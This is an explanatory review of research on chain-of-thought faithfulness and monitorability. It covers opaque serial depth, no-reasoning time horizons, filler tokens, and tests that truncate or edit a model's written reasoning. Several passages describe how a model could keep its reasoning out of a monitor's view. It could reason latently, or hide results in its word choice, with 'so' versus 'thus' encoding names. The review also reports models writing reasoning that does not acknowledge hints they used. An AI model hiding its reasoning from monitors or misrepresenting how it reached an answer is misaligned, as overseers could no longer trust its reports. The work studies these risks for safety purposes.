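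Patel's rule makes sense for measuring how well a model suppresses reading in its forward passes. Someone testing written reasoning has to allow written steps, because those are what the test studies. If a model answers "green" immediately but "red" after describing the letters, the description may well have helped. The tester should still treat code separately from written steps, because a program that checks the colour of the pixels never processes the word's meaning, so its success isn't evidence of how the model would have resolved the conflict.

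### Competition between associations

These tasks are best at measuring how strongly a familiar association competes with the answer that the instructions require. Wang's redefined words show this competition most directly. All 11 versions of the Qwen2.5, Gemma-2, OLMo and Mistral models showed interference on average, even though they wrote no reasoning. The average effects ranged from 1.31 to 2.71 on the logarithmic scale, so the familiar meaning made the required answer roughly four to 15 times less likely relative to its rival. In three of the four kinds of redefinition, interference was greater when the model already preferred the rival more strongly. The exception was redefining a word as its opposite. These models are small and newer ones have replaced them, but the method would work on any model whose probabilities a tester can read.

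Wang also located some of the competition inside five of the smaller models. Wang copied their internal states from the neutral prompt into the conflicting one at the defined word, its new meaning and the later question, which restored between 92% and 106% of the lost gap. This shows which parts of the prompt carry the conflict, but not whether the models processed the two meanings together or one after the other.

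The size of the gap also can't show whether a model processes the ink and the word in parallel or in series. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running total that later layers use. In a simplified example, the red ink adds 6 to the gap in favour of "red", and the word GREEN subtracts 4. The final gap is 2 whether both contributions arrive in the same layer or the word's arrives ten layers before the ink's. Weakening each contribution separately, as psychologists do with their contrasts, doesn't distinguish these two cases. If the ink adds 5 instead of 6, the gap shrinks by 1 whatever the word contributes, so the contrast is zero in both. A tester who took zero as a sign of serial processing would be wrong about the model in which both contributions arrive in the same layer.

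Interference also can't show whether written reasoning causes an answer. Suppose a model is shown the word GREEN in red ink, writes "The ink is green" and then answers "green". The word may have determined the answer before the model wrote anything, and the sentence may merely agree with it. Or the word may have affected only the sentence, and the model copied its answer from there. The tester would record the same error in both cases and would have to edit the sentence to tell them apart.

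## Measuring what a model can work out without writing

Someone testing a language model can often look up its design, whereas psychologists have to infer from response times whether people process things in series. A standard transformer's design limits how many steps it can do one after another before it writes something. Mimicry doesn't undermine this limit, because the limit doesn't depend on how the model behaves. The limit doesn't show that the model handles any particular problem serially. But if a model can solve a problem only by writing out steps, those steps must contribute to its solution.

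### Why a late result needs a written token

A hypothetical model has six layers, each of which can do one step of a problem. A user tells it who manages whom in a company and asks who is ten levels above Ann. The first layer finds Ann's manager, the second finds that person's manager, and so on. The sixth finds the person six levels above Ann, so the model runs out of layers with four steps left.

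Processing more tokens doesn't get the model any further, because information can move up the layers and across to later tokens but never down to a lower layer. A layer can use earlier tokens, but only what the layers below it computed for them. The sixth layer can therefore start from the person at level five, whom the fifth layer found in the previous pass, and go up one more level, but that only reaches level six again. Only a seventh layer could start from the person at level six.

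Suppose the model writes the name of the person at level six, Farah. The word enters the next pass at the bottom layer, and the model needs only four layers to reach level ten. Each token it writes allows up to six more steps. Korbak and colleagues use this reasoning to argue that a model has to write down intermediate results to complete any long enough chain of dependent steps.

### Counting operations instead of layers

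Layers are an awkward unit, because it isn't always clear what counts as one and some involve more computation than others. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) instead counts simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. It treats a model as a circuit of these operations. The circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output, so it measures how many operations must happen in sequence, regardless of how many happen in parallel. For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but the depth is only three, because a circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of sums, then the last pair.

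The depth of a model is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function:

depth = minimum over all circuits of (longest path in the circuit).

The circuit can't be enormously larger than the model. Otherwise, a giant table of every possible input and its answer would make any model look shallow. The opaque serial depth is the longest stretch of computation between points where it passes through something people can read, such as a written token. In an ordinary transformer, that stretch is one forward pass.

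Finding the shallowest circuit is practically impossible for a real model, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds from the circuit that the model's design already describes. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length, the bounds range from 4,490 operations for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest. The bound for the largest is

11,322 + 20 × log₂ T,

where T is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations. These are not steps of reasoning, and a real model would need many of them to find Ann's manager.

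The depth of a problem is also hard to determine. A model that correctly identifies an employee's manager ten levels up in one pass may have done only four steps in sequence, rather than ten. It could first link every employee to the person two levels up, all at once. It could then combine those links to jump four levels, and combine them again to jump eight. In the fourth step, it could add a jump of two to a jump of eight to reach level ten. Complexity theorists believe that some problems have no shortcut of this kind, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a type of planning problem as an example. But nobody can usually say what depth an ordinary maths question requires. The bound shows that a limit exists and how a change in design would move it, but experiments are needed to find out which problems fall within it.

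A paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research makes the effect of design easier to see. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17).

L is the number of layers, d is the width of a layer (how many numbers it holds for each token) and S is the length of the text in tokens. A model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 60 × (48 + 17 + 17), or 4,920. Doubling the width raises the depth by only 5%, to 5,160, but doubling the number of layers doubles it. This is why the number of parameters was a poor proxy for serial processing in the interference tests.

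### What counts as readable

Sheffield and colleagues mainly differ from Brown-Cohen and colleagues in how they decide what is readable. Sheffield and colleagues count a token as readable if the model first learned it from ordinary text or other material people can understand. Developers must not have added new symbols since then, or changed the model to treat its tokens as a code for some other kind of data. A developer can apply this rule before training a model. The drawback is that written reasoning counts as readable even if later training turns it into gibberish.

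By this measure, no open model that writes out its reasoning has a depth above 17,000. Other designs could be far deeper, because they let results return to the first layer without any text. A looped transformer runs its layers several times before it writes a token, which multiplies its depth by the number of loops. A design called COCONUT feeds the model's final internal state back into the first layer, so a thousand such steps make it a thousand times as deep. With that design, the six-layer model could reach level ten without writing any names.

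The distinction already matters for leading models. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) mentions that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has announced that Astra's computation is less than twice as deep as GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the OpenAI models just before it. Outsiders can't calculate its depth without knowing the design.

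A judgement about readability can greatly change the result. Google's DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, rather than writing one token at a time. Each round passes on the current draft and a large set of numbers that people can't read directly. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) compares DiffusionGemma with the ordinary Gemma 4 model it is based on.

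| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if what passes between rounds is readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if it is not | 608,016 | 28.6 |

These figures come from an automatic calculator. For Gemma 3, its results were about 28% higher than hand calculations, so the figures are best compared only with each other. The largest figure is a worst case, because DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds.

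Engels and colleagues then tested whether the unreadable numbers matter. When they reduced the numbers to the information in a few likely tokens at each position, the model did as well as before on coding, maths and science tests. Most tokens with a probability above 3% were guesses at the final word in that position or a nearby one, or words similar to it. This is good evidence for the lower figure, at least for this model. Engels and colleagues warn that a model trained differently could use the same channel in a way that people can't read.

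### Forcing an immediate answer

A tester can measure what a model can do without writing by making it answer immediately, then comparing its accuracy with and without written reasoning. Suppose it solves 90 out of 100 problems with written reasoning and 30 without. At least 60 of the 90 must be problems it got wrong when it couldn't write, and there may be more, because it may have solved some problems only when it answered immediately. The comparison doesn't show whether the reasoning helped with the rest of the 90. Models can also answer the same question differently on different runs, so the tester should ask each question several times.

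The comparison fails if the model writes out any reasoning when it is supposed to answer without it. Many models write reasoning that the user never sees, and a model may also put its working into the answer, as in "The third side is 13, so the perimeter is 30". Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tried to prevent this with instructions and restrictions on the format of the answer. A follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, reports a check of 71,000 responses that found no hidden reasoning.

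Even with these precautions, a right answer might come from memory, so the problems should be new to the model. A wrong answer might mean only that the model isn't used to answering so abruptly. Ward and colleagues give this as one reason to treat their results as a lower bound on what models can do.

### Filler tokens

A tester can also give a model more tokens to process without letting it write anything useful. On a set of fairly easy competition maths problems, Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right when it had to answer immediately, and 51% when the prompt also contained the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem. Rows of dots and nonsense Latin worked about as well as numbers, and the way the prompt described this filler made practically no difference.

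Filler tokens help because the model runs all its layers on every one of them. Suppose a question contains 40 separate sums, and the six-layer model can work on five sums at each token. Eight tokens let it do all 40 at the same time in its lower layers, and the last token can collect the results in the upper ones. But filler, such as the rows of dots that Pfau, Merrill and Bowman used, can't carry a result from a late layer back to the first, so it adds practically no depth. It could still help with the question about Ann if the extra room let the model use the shortcut with jumps of two, four and eight levels. So a model that does better with filler on a problem that looks serial has not necessarily done more steps in sequence.

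GPT-6 Astra benefits more from filler than Opus 4.5 did. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, 500 numbers of filler raised its accuracy on competition maths by 12.4 percentage points, from 77.1%. A thousand numbers did no better. On one set of questions about scheming, however, even ten numbers lowered accuracy by about 14 points.

Filler is a useful control for written reasoning because both give a model extra tokens. Opus 4.5's accuracy on the maths problems rose from 45% to about 91% when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. The extra tokens alone may explain the first six points of that rise, but they are unlikely to explain most of the other 40. The filler was much shorter than the reasoning could be, but very large amounts of filler often made models less accurate.

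### Three minutes and forty minutes

Researchers usually express the limit in human time. Ward and colleagues measured the 50% time horizon, which is how long a person typically takes on tasks that a model gets right half the time. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks that included maths, coding, general knowledge and tool use. The human times assume that the person has a calculator, pencil and paper. Some came from existing data or small trials, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve of success rate against human time and took the point where the curve crossed 50% as the time horizon.

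GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about three minutes without written reasoning. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Across all the models, the horizon doubled roughly once a year.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a similar measurement in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. Earlier models had reached an estimated six minutes at most.

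The two studies used different tasks and different human standards, so their results don't show that Astra can do 13 times as much as GPT-5.5. AISI measured only maths, which probably raised its figure, because Ward and colleagues combined many kinds of task, some of which models find much harder. AISI also used a faster person as its standard, which probably lowered its figure. A problem that takes a strong competition student five minutes might take most people 20, so Ward and colleagues would count it as a longer task.

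A fairer comparison uses the same benchmarks for both models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports Astra's results on 37 of the earlier study's benchmarks. It puts Astra's horizon between eight minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. On competition maths alone, the estimate was about 24 minutes, fairly close to AISI's.

Those estimates are rough because the benchmarks had become too easy. Astra got at least 98% on ten of them, and a curve fitted to the short-answer results crossed 50% at two and a half hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with problems that would take a person two to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail every one. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. One commenter objected that Astra might well solve some problems of that length, and would say only that its horizon is probably above eight minutes. The objection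 seems only partly right to me, since Astra still fails many short puzzles, but it makes the upper end of the range hard to trust.

Astra's horizon also varied by task. Among the benchmarks that gave a usable estimate, it ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle, to 2.6 hours for a task that involved monitoring another model. A single figure for a model is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on any particular problem.

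The limit also moves as developers improve pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. An OpenAI study by Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models reason better without writing if they have lower perplexity after pretraining. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Some design changes also improved reasoning without writing. draganover compiles other evidence that this ability correlates strongly with perplexity.

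According to Sheffield and colleagues, open models have become only slightly deeper since GPT-4, with one recent exception, yet time horizons without writing have kept doubling. The two trends come from different sets of models, but they suggest that models have learned to do more with the depth they have. Limits measured on older models may therefore not apply to newer ones.

### When the text was needed

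Suppose a tester asks a model two questions, 100 times each with written reasoning and 100 times without.

| | Correct without writing | Correct with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Hard question | 2 | 90 |
| Easy question | 95 | 97 |

Without help from the text, the model should have answered the hard question correctly about two times, so it needed some text for roughly 88 of its 90 correct answers. It usually can't have worked out the answer before it started writing. It may still have reached the answer halfway through, and the rest of the text could then be post-hoc reasoning.

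The model would nearly always have answered the easy question correctly without writing out its reasoning, so the text may have played no part in producing the answer. But the model may still have used the text, just as someone who knows a sum by heart can still work it out on paper. The comparison can't distinguish these cases.

The 50% time horizon is a bad place to draw the line between hard and easy. With the imaginary benchmarks included, the curve for Astra is approximately

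p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/18.7)^0.55),

where p is the chance of a right answer without writing and t is the human time in minutes. The chance is 50% at 18.7 minutes, but still about 34% for a problem that takes an hour and 14% for one that takes eight hours. If Astra writes out a correct solution to an hour-long problem, it might well have found the answer without the text. The tester should run that problem, or very similar ones, without writing, and conclude that the text was needed only if the model almost always fails.

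### Text that helps without its plain meaning

Even when a model needs its written text to reach an answer, it may not be using what the words mean to a reader. The text may only give it room for more computation, as filler does. For example, a model could write several sentences of general remarks about a problem while doing the useful computation in parallel.

Text can also carry a hidden result. Suppose the six-layer model must pass on one of eight names. It could encode the name by choosing three times between two ordinary words, such as "so" and "thus", because three such choices have eight combinations. A later pass could recover the name and continue from there, while a reader would see nothing unusual. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that transformers can hide information in text undetectably. They also cite experiments from 2025 in which models that needed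 written reasoning struggled to conceal that reasoning from a monitor. They expect models to use words mostly in the ordinary way because they learn to write from human text, but warn that heavy training for correct answers could weaken this tendency.

A model may also use only part of its text. In the working for the triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, a later pass may need the number 13 to calculate the perimeter, but it doesn't need the line about 25 + 144. The model may have memorized the 13 instead of calculating it. The written 13 would then have contributed to the answer, but the written calculation would not. Comparing accuracy with and without writing can't show which parts of the text the model used, so the tester has to edit individual steps and see whether the answer changes.

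## Cutting and editing the written reasoning

A tester has to interfere with a model to find out which parts of its written reasoning it used. The tester can stop the model partway and make it answer, look for the answer in the model's internal states before it appears in the text, or change the text and let the model continue. These tests can make reasoning look more post-hoc than it is, and some can make it look less post-hoc than it is.

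### Stopping the model early

To see when a model settles on an answer, the tester first lets it finish reasoning and records its answer. They then repeat the question with only the first sentence of that reasoning, then with the first two, and so on, making the model answer immediately each time. They plot how often these forced answers match the final one. If the curve is near 100% from the start, the model would have given the same answer without writing anything, and its reasoning may be post-hoc. If the curve rises only near the end, the model didn't settle on its answer until late in the reasoning.

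Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced this test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, along with several others that researchers still use. They gave a model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions and cut its reasoning, which averaged four sentences, after each sentence. They summarised each curve by the area above it. For example, if the share of answers matching the final one rises steadily from 20% with no reasoning to 100% with all of it, the average is 60% and the score is 0.40. A model that would have given its final answer from the start scores 0. The table gives this score for four of the eight sets, and a similar score for a test in which they planted an error in the reasoning.

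| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Score, text cut | Score, error planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Completing a passage | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easy school science | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Written reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10% on the easy science questions. These rates don't simply follow the gain in accuracy. On the logic questions, reasoning often changed the answer but improved accuracy by only one point, and on the passages it changed answers for the worse. A tester who compared only accuracy with and without written reasoning would have missed this influence.

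Lanham and colleagues then compared models of different sizes with a quicker measure, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. On most tasks, this share was higher for the largest model than for one with 13 billion parameters, and the researchers concluded that larger models tend to write less faithful reasoning.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on three families of open models. They found a similar trend in some of them, but small models often gave the same answer with and without reasoning because they favoured a particular letter. To correct for this, they divided the share of unchanged answers by how often the model picked the same letter after they had shuffled the options. A weak model that always answers A scores 100 ÷ 100, or 1. A strong model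 might give the same answer with and without reasoning on 90% of questions. With four options, it would pick the same letter after a shuffle only about 25% of the time, because the right answer usually moves to a different letter, so it scores 90 ÷ 25, or 3.6.

Accuracy statistically accounted for 74% of the variation in the corrected measure, compared with 2.5% before the correction. The corrected measure therefore mostly separates models that have learned the answers from models that haven't. A model that has learned an answer will give it with or without reasoning, so giving the same answer both ways is little evidence of dishonest reasoning.

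How much a model relies on its written reasoning also depends on its training. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested eight open models on commonsense, analytical and science questions. Ordinary chat models changed their initial answer after reasoning in 25% of cases, and models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length did so in 24%. Distilled models, which learn by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning, changed their answer in 65%.

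The distilled models may have relied on the text more because they were bad at answering without it. They started out much less certain than the others. Their probability for the final answer often jumped at the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take this as a sign that the whole text was necessary, but models usually state their answer in the last step, so the jump may only mean that the model could copy it from there.

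### Early guesses and later checks

Newer models write much longer reasoning, so they have more room to continue after reaching an answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut the reasoning of three such models after every sentence. They kept only cases where the reasoning clearly helped, so the model did not already have its answer at the start.

A single sentence usually produced most of the rise in a model's confidence. When gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, worked on maths problems, its largest rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest. Scalena and colleagues call the point of the largest rise the commitment boundary. A Gemma 4 model often reached it after 13–23% of its text, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Beyond that point, the models often questioned or rechecked their answers, but cutting those sentences made practically no difference.

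A check can still be useful even if it usually leaves the answer unchanged. Suppose a model's first guess is right on 95 problems out of 100, and a later check corrects the other five. The check looks useless on the 95 because it changes nothing, but on the other five the model reaches its final answer only after the check, so the check falls before the boundary and counts as useful reasoning. There is no way to tell in advance which problems need the check. Scalena and colleagues found many cases in which a model became confident of one answer and later dropped it, and in those cases it wrote more than twice as much.

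They also changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition maths problems by up to five. When they changed a fifth of the numbers before the boundary, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed a fifth of those after it. When they changed half the numbers, the figures were 27% before the boundary and 72% after it.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the text was cut at the boundary when the earlier part was damaged, which left the model no room to correct the errors. Damage to the later text also left the answer unchanged in only 72% of runs, so text that the model doesn't need can still affect its answer.

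### Looking for the answer before the model writes it

A tester with access to the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute, may not have to force an answer after every sentence. To test for post-hoc reasoning, they can train a probe, a small classifier, to predict the model's eventual answer from activations recorded just before the first word of the reasoning. If the probe also predicts the model's answers to new questions, the answer may already have been forming when the model began to write.

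A probe's high accuracy can be misleading. If 80% of the answers are "yes", a probe that always predicts "yes" will be right 80% of the time. The probe may also use a clue in the question that the model does not use. The tester therefore needs to change the activations that the probe relies on and see whether the model's answer changes.

Scalena and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a model had no guess yet, a temporary guess or its final one. The probe for gpt-oss-20b located the point where the model reached its final guess to within two sentences in 92% of cases on maths problems, and in 69–97% on three other benchmarks. Stopping the models when the probe detected an answer shortened their reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. The probes were trained on the results of cutting the text, so their accuracy isn't independent evidence of what those results mean.

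*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) identifies internal concepts that are active both when a model answers directly and when it writes out its reasoning, then removes them from the direct run. If the direct answer changes, it depended on some of the same concepts as the written reasoning. The written reasoning might then describe the computation behind the answer fairly well, even if the model never needed to read it.

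### Planting an error

The most direct test is to change a step in the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues replaced one sentence of a model's reasoning with a mistaken version written by another model, then let the first model continue. In one algebra problem, they changed 24% to 20%. The model used the wrong figure and got 6% instead of 7.2%. Since 6% was not among the options, it chose 4.67%.

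A model that doesn't follow an error inserted into its written reasoning may still have been using that reasoning. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *the case for cot unfaithfulness is overstated*, compares the test to asking someone which language people speak in Paris and then taking control of their voice. They hear themselves explain that Paris is in France and that the French speak Italian, then regain control just in time to answer. If they say "French", they contradict what they just said, and the experimenter records that their reasoning had no effect on their answer. But they would never have said those words themselves, so their answer reveals little about how they normally reason.

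*Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University study, found signs of this problem in gpt-oss-20b. To add 111 and 435, the model writes 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. The researchers changed 511 to 611 in the middle sum and checked whether the model wrote 641 next. Across five points in the text, the model followed the altered number only 39.3% of the time. Even when it just had to repeat the final total, it gave the original total about half the time.

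Kang and colleagues conclude that in those cases the model had found its answer independently of the text. That may be true, but the researchers altered only one number. The model could have worked out the total again from the question and the other sums, even if it normally relies on the number they altered.

In a second experiment, they let the model write freely after the error and labelled 60 of the results by hand.

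| What the model did | Share |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% |
| Carried the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3% |
| Added an odd step that led back to the right answer | 10.0% |
| Gave the right answer despite its faulty reasoning | 13.3% |

A model that points out a mistake has evidently processed it, but a tester who looked only at the final answers would conclude that the model almost always ignored its text. The last two rows are much better evidence of post-hoc reasoning. In one case, the model had to add 252 and 175, but the sum in its text had been altered to begin with 252 + 500. The model then subtracted 325 to get back to 427.

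A third experiment suggests that the edit itself changes how the model works. Models draw on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. Kang and colleagues recorded the model's attention pattern on unedited problems and forced it to use the same pattern on edited ones. At one step of the addition, the model then followed the altered number in 73.3% of cases, up from 21.1%. With attention patterns from other edited problems, the figure was 14.7%, so imposing a pattern doesn't by itself explain the increase. The model normally seems to give less weight to a number that looks wrong. A simple edit can therefore make a step look unimportant even though the model would have relied on the original.

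### When editing overstates reliance

Editing can also err in the other direction. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave two small Qwen3 models chains of two to six facts about made-up names and had them write down each name they reached. In one test, the researchers replaced a name in the text. In the other, they left the text alone but replaced the model's activations at that name with those from a run in which it had written a different name. They knew in advance which answer should follow from each change.

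The larger model gave the predicted answer after 88.2% of the text edits and 76.9% of the activation swaps. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the model uses its own steps. A model may follow an edited name because the name is now in the text, even if it would have reached its original answer by another route. But the swaps may also understate reliance, because the original name was still in the text and the lower layers had processed it. Even when they swapped the activations corresponding to the underlying fact in the question, the answer changed as predicted only 83% of the time.

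Text edits probably worked better here than in Kang and colleagues' addition problems because a made-up name doesn't look wrong in itself. A model can detect a wrong sum using arithmetic it has already learned, but it has to check the list of facts to detect a misplaced name.

The smaller Qwen3 model followed the swaps in 68.4% of cases on two-step problems but only 29.7% on six-step ones, so much of its longer reasoning may not have affected its answers. However, the researchers used only runs with correct answers in the required format. That left 224 of 250 problems for the larger model but only 120 for the smaller one, so the two percentages describe different selections of problems. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) avoids this by scoring every run, whether or not the original answer was right. It also adds a placebo, an edit that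 preserves the meaning and so should not change the answer. If the placebo changes many answers, the model is reacting to the editing itself.

Rewording can also test whether a model's choice of words carries hidden information, as in the earlier example in which "so" and "thus" stood for different names. Lanham and colleagues had another model reword the beginning of the reasoning without access to the question, then had the original model write the rest. Accuracy hardly changed. They didn't reword the whole text because the final sentences nearly always state the answer, and the original model could have copied it from there.

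### Reversing the conclusion

The same problem affects a result from September 2026. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues studied a driving model that looks at the road, writes reasoning and then chooses a direction. They kept the reasoning's description of the scene but reversed the direction words, so that the reasoning stayed plausible but led to the wrong turn. The model's score for choosing directions fell from 72.14 to 16.80 out of 100. Replacing the reasoning with a fixed text that didn't match the scene reduced the score to 11.84.

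The written text clearly influenced these choices a great deal. Lin and colleagues argue that the model follows the conclusion of the reasoning and doesn't merely match words, but a model that ignored the argument and copied the word "left" would have produced the same result. A tester could tell the two apart by reversing the description of the scene and deleting the stated direction, so that the model would have to work out the turn from the description.

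The influence was also much weaker on a second task, plotting a path to a target. Reversing the direction words increased the model's average error only from 1.83 to 1.88 metres. A path contains far more detail than a direction word, so the model probably took most of that detail from the image.

A version of the model that wrote no reasoning scored 73.49 on directions, slightly better than the version that wrote it. Lin and colleagues trained the two versions differently, so this isn't the same model with its reasoning removed. The result still shows that written reasoning can control a model's answers on a task that doesn't require it, so a tester can't assume that unnecessary reasoning has no effect.

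### Swapping reasoning between runs

A tester can avoid unnatural errors by using reasoning that the model wrote in another run. This also lets the tester divide an influence on the answer into the part that acts through the written reasoning and the part that bypasses it. The following numbers are invented.

A model answers B to a multiple-choice question in 30% of runs. If the question includes a hint that B is right, it answers B in 80%. To find out what causes the 50-point increase, the tester saves reasoning from runs with and without the hint and pastes each sample into both versions of the question.

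| Question | Reasoning pasted in | Answers B |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | From a run without the hint | 30% |
| Without the hint | From a run with the hint | 70% |
| With the hint | From a run without the hint | 35% |
| With the hint | From a run with the hint | 80% |

Without the hint, the hinted reasoning still raises the frequency of B from 30% to 70%. These 40 points are the mediated effect, which the hint has through the text. The hint with unhinted reasoning raises the frequency only to 35%, so the direct effect, which bypasses the text, is 5 points. The remaining 5 points appear only when the hint and the hinted reasoning are both present, perhaps because the hint makes the model more likely to follow the reasoning.

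The calculation for the last part is the contrast that psychologists use to separate serial from parallel processing:

(80 − 70) − (35 − 30) = 5.

Here it measures whether the two routes reinforce each other, and has nothing to do with the order of operations. A tester who kept the hint in place and changed only the reasoning would measure a mediated effect of 80 − 35, or 45 points, which includes the 5 points that need both routes. It is therefore best to report all four percentages.

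Measuring the small effects takes many runs. With 100 independent runs per row, the standard error is about 6 points for the 40-point effect and 9 points for the last 5 points. The tester would be confident that the text mattered, but couldn't tell whether the routes reinforced each other at all. Reducing the 9-point standard error to 2.5 points would take about 1,300 runs per row.

Much of the mediated effect may also come from copying. If the hinted reasoning usually ends with "so the answer is B", the model can copy its answer from that sentence. The tester should repeat the experiment without the concluding sentences. If the hinted reasoning then produces B in 45% of runs instead of 70%, and the 30% baseline doesn't change, 25 of the 40 points depended on the stated conclusion and 15 on the rest of the text.

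Even a large mediated effect doesn't rule out post-hoc reasoning. The hint may settle the answer as B before the model writes anything. The model then writes an argument to fit that answer, and the argument passes on the hint's influence when the model reads it back and answers B. The tester can check for this by cutting all the reasoning from the hinted runs. If the model still answers B in 80% of them, the hint was probably enough to settle the answer, even though different reasoning could still have overturned it.

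### Measuring the effect of each sentence

Swapping whole texts doesn't show which sentences mattered. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues at IBM, 2026) introduces AttriCoT, a method that measures how each sentence affects every later one.

1. Split the question and the reasoning into sentences.
2. Remove one sentence and run the rest through the model.
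3. Record how much less likely the model now finds each later sentence it originally wrote.
4. Repeat for every other sentence, and fit an equation that gives each one a weight.

For each written sentence, the equation is

log P(sentence) ≈ constant + sum of the weights of the earlier sentences present.

In the triangle problem, removing "the square root of 169 is 13" should make "5 + 12 + 13 = 30" much less likely, so it gets a large weight, while removing "I need the third side" may hardly change the likelihood. If the question has five sentences and the reasoning has 20, this takes only 25 extra runs, and the model doesn't have to write anything new.

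Wei and colleagues tested the weights by removing the highest-ranked sentences and measuring how much less likely the later text became. On school maths problems, AttriCoT scored 139 for one model with eight billion parameters, and the best rival method scored 123. When the researchers asked the model which earlier sentences were important, its rankings scored 61. This suggests that the model was poor at identifying what its own text depended on, although the scoring favours AttriCoT because both work by removing sentences.

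The method also showed that the models depended heavily on the question at the start, less as their reasoning developed, and then more again roughly 50–80% of the way through. Wei and colleagues think the models were returning to the question to check an answer, though they have not yet tested this. That explanation would fit the rechecking that Scalena and colleagues observed.

Removing one sentence at a time can miss the effect of repeated information. If the model writes the number 13 in two sentences, removing either leaves the other, so both may get weights near zero even though the model needed one of them. A version of AttriCoT that also removes some pairs of sentences scored slightly better, but its equation still adds up separate weights, so it can't properly represent a case in which either sentence is enough. The method also measures how likely the original wording is, and a sentence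 can affect the wording of the next step without affecting the answer.

### Does honest reasoning have to determine the answer?

Many of these tests assume that a question should lead to written reasoning, and that the answer should depend on that reasoning alone. nostalgebraist argues that this dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for the reasoning to reflect how the model reached its answer.

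Written reasoning can be accurate even if the answer doesn't depend on it, because the same internal computation can produce both. Suppose a model works out 47 × 36 in one pass by adding 1,410 and 282, and then writes those two numbers followed by 1,692. Changing 282 in the text may not affect the answer, because the model has already computed the answer. The text is post-hoc reasoning by the definition used so far, but it still describes the computation accurately.

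It isn't sufficient because the model may use the text in a way that a reader wouldn't expect, such as by hiding a message in its word choice. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found a more ordinary mismatch when they added misleading hints to questions. Some distilled models wrote reasoning that steadily raised the probability of the hinted answer without ever acknowledging that they used the hint. Other models acknowledged the hint in text that had almost no effect on the answer.

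nostalgebraist also doubts that depending only on the text is desirable. In the Paris example, the only way to pass the test is to say something false. For someone who wants to monitor a model, however, the dependence still matters. If a model's answer doesn't depend on its text, the text may happen to be accurate, but the monitor needs other evidence to know that it is.

### The case that reasoning is mainly latent

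In April 2026, Wenshuo Wang, in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argued that researchers should by default look for a model's reasoning in its internal states instead of its text. Wang compares three hypotheses about what does most of the work when a model reasons in several steps:

- The internal states do, and the text shows only part of what happens in them.
- The written text does.
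- The extra computation does, whether the model spends it on sentences, on filler or on trying several answers.

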